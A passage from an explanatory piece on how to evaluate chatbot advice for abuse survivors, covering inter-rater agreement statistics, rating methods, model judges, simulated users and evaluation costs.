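The raters agree on 92% of the answers in both sets. Randolph's kappa assumes that someone guessing would use each label equally often. With two labels, chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 0.84.

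Krippendorff's alpha estimates chance agreement from the labels the raters chose. In the second set, 94% of their labels were "fine" and 6% were "biased", so two people guessing at those rates would agree 0.94² + 0.06² = 88.7% of the time. Alpha is therefore (0.92 − 0.887) ÷ (1 − 0.887) = 0.29, ignoring a small correction for sample size.

The lower figure is more useful to a developer who wants to find the biased answers. In the second set, the raters agreed on only two of the ten answers that at least one of them had flagged. Publishing the counts as well as the statistic would make this obvious.

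### Careless raters or different lives

Prakash and colleagues used the intraclass correlation to measure how closely abuse survivors agreed in their ratings. This is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the answers, rather than from differences between raters or chance. Agreement was poor, below 0.4, for both survivors' confidence in following the advice and the difficulty of the advice.

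Carelessness may explain some of the disagreement among raters, but probably not all of it, because the researchers used attention checks and removed invalid responses. The answers could also have been similarly easy to follow, leaving little real difference for raters to agree on. Survivors' circumstances also differ, so a separate phone plan may be easy for one survivor to get and impossible for another.

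A good way to tell real disagreement from random ratings is to ask the same people again a week later. If the first survivor still finds the phone plan easy and the second still finds it impossible, they disagree for a reason. If their ratings change at random, they may be rating carelessly or not understand the question. It also helps to ask people for their reasons and to check whether people in similar circumstances agree.

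More raters can compensate for random error. If *r* is the reliability of one person's rating and *k* is the number of raters, then

reliability of the average = *k* × *r* ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*]

If a single rating has a reliability (*r*) of 0.3, the average of four ratings has a reliability of 0.63, and the average of ten has 0.81. Even with a reliable average, an evaluation should also report how many people could not follow the advice and what stopped them.

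High agreement between raters can also be uninformative. Before dividing up the work, the two experts in the abuse study both rated a sample of 30 answers. Their kappa was 0.75 for completeness and 0.73 for safety. They agreed completely about accuracy because they rated all 30 answers as fully accurate. They later found inaccuracies in at least 44% of each chatbot's answers, so 30 fully accurate answers would have been extremely unlikely. The sample may have been unusual, or the experts may have become stricter. Either way, the check could not show whether they would agree on which answers were inaccurate.

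### The rating method can change the ranking

In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues tested six ways of collecting people's judgements. Twenty participants evaluated texts by GPT-4, Llama 2, Luminous Base and Mistral for honesty and comprehensibility. Five people used each of the four numerical methods, and everyone could also comment in writing and in an interview.

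| Method | Overall ranking, best to worst | Estimated cost of comparing four models |
|---|---|---|
| Rating each text from 1 to 5 | GPT-4, Llama 2, Luminous, Mistral | €169 |
| Choosing the best and worst of four texts | GPT-4, Llama 2, Luminous, Mistral | €2,179 |
| Agreeing or disagreeing that a text meets each criterion | GPT-4, Llama 2, Luminous, Mistral | €2,492 |
| Comparing every pair of texts | GPT-4, Luminous, Llama 2, Mistral | €3,673 |

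Comparing pairs reversed the middle two models. It also put Llama 2 last for comprehensibility, although Mistral was last overall. Different people used each method, with only five per group, so the reversal may be due to the raters rather than the method. The cost estimates are also rough because they depend on results from the same small groups.

The choice of texts had a clearer effect. Popp and colleagues chose one of the best and one of the worst texts from each model. Luminous produced the top-rated text under several of the methods, but GPT-4 had the best average because its worst text was better than the other models' worst. Comparing only the best texts would have given a different winner. For advice, the worst answers matter more, since someone who receives one may have no other answer to compare it with.

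The interviews revealed problems that the scores did not. Nearly half of the participants found it hard to judge whether a text was honest, and some could not tell "readability" from "fluency" or "comprehensibility" from "understandability". Few participants mentioned these difficulties in their written comments until a researcher reminded them that they could. Asking raters to explain the criteria in their own words before they begin could prevent some of this confusion.

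### When a model does the judging

Meiklejohn and colleagues compared their model judge with experts on one answer to each *HelpBench* question. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.96 for facts, 0.78 for delivery and 0.85 overall. Squaring the first two figures shows that the judge's scores account for about 92% of the variation in the experts' scores for facts, but only 61% for delivery. Checking whether an answer mentions a particular tool is fairly easy, but people can reasonably disagree about whether it contains too many steps. The researchers suspect that both they and the model applied the delivery criteria inconsistently.

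These correlations may be slightly inflated, because the team kept refining the judge's instructions until the correlations stopped improving. Correlation is also unaffected by errors that are the same for every answer. A judge that scored every answer ten points higher than the experts did would correlate perfectly with them. It would rank the models correctly but greatly underestimate how many answers score below 65%.

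Model judges can also influence which criteria a team keeps. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) describes developers who worked with teaching experts and a model judge to evaluate a chatbot. They found the automated scores inconsistent at times and looked for criteria that gave different models different scores. This is a reasonable way to choose between models, but if every model fails to warn that removing spyware can provoke an abuser, a team might drop the criterion about that warning because it doesn't separate them, even though it may be the most important one in the rubric.

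With simulated users, researchers can run thousands of conversations and change one fact at a time, such as whether the user lives with the abuser. But simulated users may cope better than people do, as they did in the Oxford trial. The questions in *Safe for Whom?* may also be clearer than what real people would write, because GPT-4o-mini turned the users' circumstances into tidy introductions. A frightened person might write two words about the debt and a paragraph about an argument with the bank.

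Developers should test simulated users before relying on them. They could give the same cases to simulated users and 50 real people, then compare which facts each group leaves out and which answers it misunderstands. Matching the average success rate isn't enough, because simulated users who succeed as often as people but fail on different cases would lead developers to fix the wrong answers.

### Dividing the work

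Szymanski and colleagues suggest that experts write detailed criteria first, models handle generic checks, and lay users comment on clarity during ordinary usability testing. They have not tried this in practice. It also leaves out lived-experience raters and tests of understanding, which the fuller division below includes:

| Task | Who should do it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Write criteria for facts and safety, using several user profiles | Experts who have not seen any answers | They can't foresee every mistake |
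| Score all the answers | Model judge | It is less reliable on delivery than on facts |
| Search for failures in long conversations | Simulated users | They may explain problems better than people do |
| Take a test of understanding | Intended readers, including weak readers | Those who struggle most are hard to recruit |
| Say what would stop them from following the advice | Lived-experience raters | They may not know that a step is dangerous |
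| Recheck a sample of the model judge's scores | Experts who did not write the criteria | They may be tired or in a hurry |

Experts account for most of the cost. Suppose an evaluation has 100 questions, and two experts each spend an hour on the rubric for every question. At €80 an hour, that costs €16,000. Having an expert recheck 100 answers for 15 minutes each adds €2,000. Paying 200 readers €12 an hour to take a half-hour comprehension test costs €1,200.

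Raters with lived experience can be cheap. Prakash and colleagues paid 1,133 people $0.40 each for a screening survey and 114 survivors $3.50 each for the main one. The total was about $850, or $1.50 per rating, before any fees to the recruitment website. More than half of it was spent on finding the survivors. At €7 a person, 100 such raters would add €700 to the example evaluation, bringing its cost to €19,900 plus the fees for running the models. Leaving out both groups of users would save less than 10%.

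Prakash and colleagues did not ask survivors to discuss their own abuse with the chatbots, because doing so might have retraumatised them, but this made the test less realistic. Rubrics go out of date when an app moves a setting or a court changes a deadline, so experts have to be paid again to update them.

Averaging the groups' scores would waste much of the effort of collecting them. If experts consider an answer unsafe but survivors find it easy to follow, it should fail, because being easy to follow makes it more dangerous. When half the survivors could not carry out an answer that experts consider safe, the developer needs to offer those survivors a different first step.
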